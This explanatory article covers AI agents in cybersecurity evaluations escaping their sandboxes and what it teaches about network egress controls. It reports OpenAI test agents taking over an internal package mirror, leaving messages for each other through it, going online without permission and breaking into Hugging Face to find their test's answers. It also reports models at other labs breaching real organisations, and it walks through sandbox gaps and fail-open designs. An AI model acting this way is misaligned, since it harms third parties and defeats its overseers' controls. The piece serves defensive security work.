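The agents wanted the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them, so they broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to tests of this kind. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site.

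OpenAI had chosen the mirror partly as a precaution, so that sandboxes wouldn't contact public registries directly. For an agent that just installs packages, allowing one internal server is probably much stricter than allowing 30 public registries. But the mirror was complicated software connected to both the sandbox and the internet. An egress proxy is also connected to both, although a simple one does far less and should have fewer weaknesses.

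### Warnings in May and June

The July break-in followed two months of smaller incidents. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox couldn't reach. It tried to get online through the mirror and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent exchanging messages with others through the mirror, and agents using the internet without permission.

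On 27 June, a security tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. These agents were using the mirror to leave messages for each other and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. By then, agents had administrator control of the mirror.

Heavy use by the agents made the mirror unavailable on 4 July, and the investigation that followed uncovered the takeover. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed, but an agent reached a public website just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came online.

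OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports that the company admitted some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's report may not describe everything that could have been noticed in May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

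OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. Suspicious network traffic may have seemed normal to them during a test of hacking skills. If so, they mistook a warning sign for expected activity, much like an owner who assumes an unfamiliar address has something to do with her accountant.

### Network limits that held

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got online through the mirror.

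The default-deny rule had worked even against an agent that had escaped its sandbox, which is good evidence for enforcing network limits outside the machine where the agent runs. The case is also a clear example of how little such a limit achieves when the agent can bypass it through an approved service.

Much the same happened at Hugging Face. The agents attacked from a program they had taken over, which another company's customer was running online. According to Hugging Face's timeline, this outside machine had no direct network path to the company's cluster, the group of servers that run its services. The agents got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users, and they received results through Hugging Face's own interface and datasets. Hugging Face can't just close that route, because its business is accepting other people's data. Instead, it fixed the weaknesses in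 the processing system and tightened the controls on its clusters.

Limits on individual credentials also helped in at least one case. One agent took a credential from a Hugging Face server and tried to read more of the cluster's records and secrets, but the credential didn't permit it. Other agents obtained credentials with much wider access and used some of them to get around the network protections on the company's private code.

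### What OpenAI changed after 20 July

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity involving the mirror's credentials. The company blocked the test from running, at first denied all outbound access from its research sandboxes, and later removed Artifactory from them.

Under the new design, high-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service. The one exception is a service that supplies cached web content for specific workflows. Firewalls separate from the sandbox enforce these limits, so an agent that breaks out of the sandbox must still get past them. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion, exfiltration and unusual volumes of traffic.

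The company has also shifted the burden of proof for stopping a run. Its systems now examine models' written reasoning and actions and page staff about the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had this rule applied to the alert on 27 June, the run would have paused unless staff could show that nothing was wrong.

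### How far the incident applies to ordinary agents

This was a test with reduced safeguards, not a customer deployment. OpenAI had left out the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The model behind most of the activity was an internal prototype trained to be persistent and assigned to exploit vulnerabilities. Some of its tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed through the mirror came from those 198.

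An agent doing ordinary office work has less reason to attack the systems around it, and it usually runs with more protection. OpenAI reports that running models with ChatGPT's software and instructions could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's Auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that the company checked. OpenAI ran both tests itself after the incident, and neither measured how often an agent doing ordinary work would look for a way around its gate.

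The agent on 8 May had a fairly normal job, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. It was a model in training, and its attempt to use the mirror failed. Still, office agents often come across missing files and broken links, so this earlier, smaller event may be more relevant to most companies than the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Making a listed service safer

GitLab's post recommends restricting the mirror's outbound connections to the registries it mirrors, which makes $R(d)$ in the formula above much smaller. An agent that took over the mirror's requests could then reach little more than if those registries were on its own allowlist. It could still reach some places where strangers can post, because public registries accept packages from outsiders. A mirror that supplies models from Hugging Face would also need to keep that site open.

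The operator can also limit which of the mirror's functions the agent can use. A build only needs to download files, so GitLab advises blocking access to the mirror's administrative and configuration functions. OpenAI partly did this on 5 and 6 July, and its agents were online again by 8 July. Allowing only the few operations a build uses would be stricter than closing known weaknesses one by one, but it can't help if the weakness is in an operation the agent needs.

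GitLab suggests monitoring the mirror because its normal traffic varies little. Connections are short, downloads are small and most requests succeed. An operator can set alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of administrative functions.

Monitoring can help more when agents need more time. GitLab's post, written two weeks before OpenAI published the full report, describes an escape that took about an hour. But the report shows that agents had been using the mirror to get online since May. Defenders had weeks to notice, and OpenAI's alert on 27 June came 14 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Better detection might have given an earlier warning, but the run would still have continued unless somebody acted on it.

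GitLab's broadest recommendation is to treat any internal service an untrusted agent can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. A company that did this would probably give each agent its own credentials. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes shared one credential for the mirror, and agents exploited it to gain administrator control.

### Connections that the gate doesn't cover

All of these measures depend on the agent's traffic reaching a gate, and some of it may not. GitHub's firewall for Copilot covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. It doesn't cover MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools and data, or the setup steps that a team configures for the agent's machine.

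The setup steps are probably the smaller gap because the team decides what they do, though they can still run a stranger's code if they install a malicious package. MCP servers matter more because the agent chooses what to send them. Suppose a team connects Copilot to an MCP server that can post in the company's chat system, and a planted instruction makes the agent post private code in a channel that includes outsiders. The firewall doesn't check that message because it goes through the MCP server, although it would block the agent from uploading the same code to an unfamiliar site from the command line.

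GitHub discloses these limits and warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that customers shouldn't consider it a comprehensive security solution. An administrator who reads only the settings page, where the firewall is marked as enabled, could easily think it covers more than it does. The team in this example needs a second gate on the chat tool, such as a list of permitted channels.

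### Jobs that run without the sandbox

In GitLab's system, the gate can be missing entirely. GitLab runs many agent jobs, which it calls flows, on separate machines called runners. A sandbox restricts each flow to an allowlist of domains, but only if the flow's environment has the sandbox software and allows it to create the necessary isolation.

If either is missing, the flow by default fails open and runs without the sandbox. GitLab puts a warning in the job's log, but the agent can reach any destination the runner can. The administrator's allowlist stays in the settings but has no effect on that flow.

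Administrators can now select a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a flow fail instead of running without one. Suppose a company runs 10,000 flows a month and a faulty environment leaves 100 of them without a sandbox. By default, those flows run with no network restrictions and log warnings that perhaps nobody reads. With the stricter setting, they fail, and somebody who needs the results will probably report the problem.

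GitLab says the stricter setting can't guarantee isolation in projects that use a custom environment or setup script, because the setting looks for the sandbox command by name and such a project controls which program runs under that name. GitLab recommends also restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the runner's host. Such a firewall should keep working after the agent's own environment has failed, as OpenAI's outbound controls did on 9 July.

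Failing open lets people keep working when the sandbox causes trouble. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that on 3 June, after a change to the default configuration, flows in projects that used it couldn't start while the sandbox was active. The sandbox's proxy didn't support a kind of connection they needed. Projects with custom setups weren't affected. A team with a deadline that day would have had a good reason to turn the sandbox off. Failing closed is easier to maintain if the sandbox is reliable and somebody can repair it quickly.

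The sandbox also doesn't cover every way of using GitLab's agents. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* says that agents in a developer's editor or in the web chat rely mainly on human approval unless administrators restrict their tools. GitLab has since documented a local sandbox for agents that run on developers' own computers.

A gate can work and still allow everything because nobody has given it any rules. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a system that decides which tools an agent may use. The system gives the agent no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps returning errors, but it always allows a tool that nobody has written a rule for. Forgetting to write a rule is probably more common than repeated lookup errors.

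Defaults can also differ between versions of the same product. Docker has users choose a network preset for sandboxes on their own computers, while its online launcher automatically applies a preset called Open. A team that moves its agents from one to the other should check the rules again.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the evaluations and that the incidents dated back to April. According to Axios, Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

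OpenAI's agents had to find unknown weaknesses in an approved service. Anthropic's case seems to have involved a more ordinary error, with the test environment allowing access that its designers hadn't intended. An allowlist containing only the practice targets would have kept the models away from other organisations, but only if the list was correct and the environment enforced it. Both companies specialise in AI and knew their tests were dangerous, so a business setting up its first email agent is unlikely to make fewer configuration mistakes.

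### Testing the rules in place

Reading the settings can reveal some of these mistakes. LatticeFlow's *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* describes an automated check for agents hosted by Anthropic. The check gives a score of 1 if the configuration restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations and 0 otherwise. LatticeFlow says the check doesn't verify that the restriction is enforced while the agent runs. A check of this type would give a 1 to a GitLab project with a perfect allowlist and no working sandbox.

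Docker recommends trying a connection from inside the sandbox and reading the log to see whether the rules allowed it. This is more reliable than checking the settings, because Docker's policy screen doesn't show every rule that applies to a sandbox. The test finds only certain faults, and it should cover each route the agent has, including its tool servers.

| Fault | Does an attempt to reach an unlisted site reveal it? |
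|---|---|
| The sandbox is missing | Yes, if the runner has internet access |
| A tool server is outside the firewall | Only if the attempt goes through that server |
| A test environment can reach real organisations | Yes, if the tester tries an address outside the practice network |
| A listed site accepts posts from strangers | No, because the site is on the list |
| A listed service has an unknown weakness | No, because the direct connection fails as it should |

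OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident. Even on 9 July, a simple connection test would have passed, because the network controls blocked the direct route. Somebody would have had to attack the mirror to find its weakness. OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to do this regularly. Few other companies can do the same with their own staff, which is another reason to restrict the mirror's internet access rather than rely on it having no weaknesses.

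OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Connection tests are easy to repeat, so a company could have each agent environment try to contact an unlisted address that the company owns, once a day and after every change. If the connection succeeds, the company can stop the agents in that environment until somebody finds out why.
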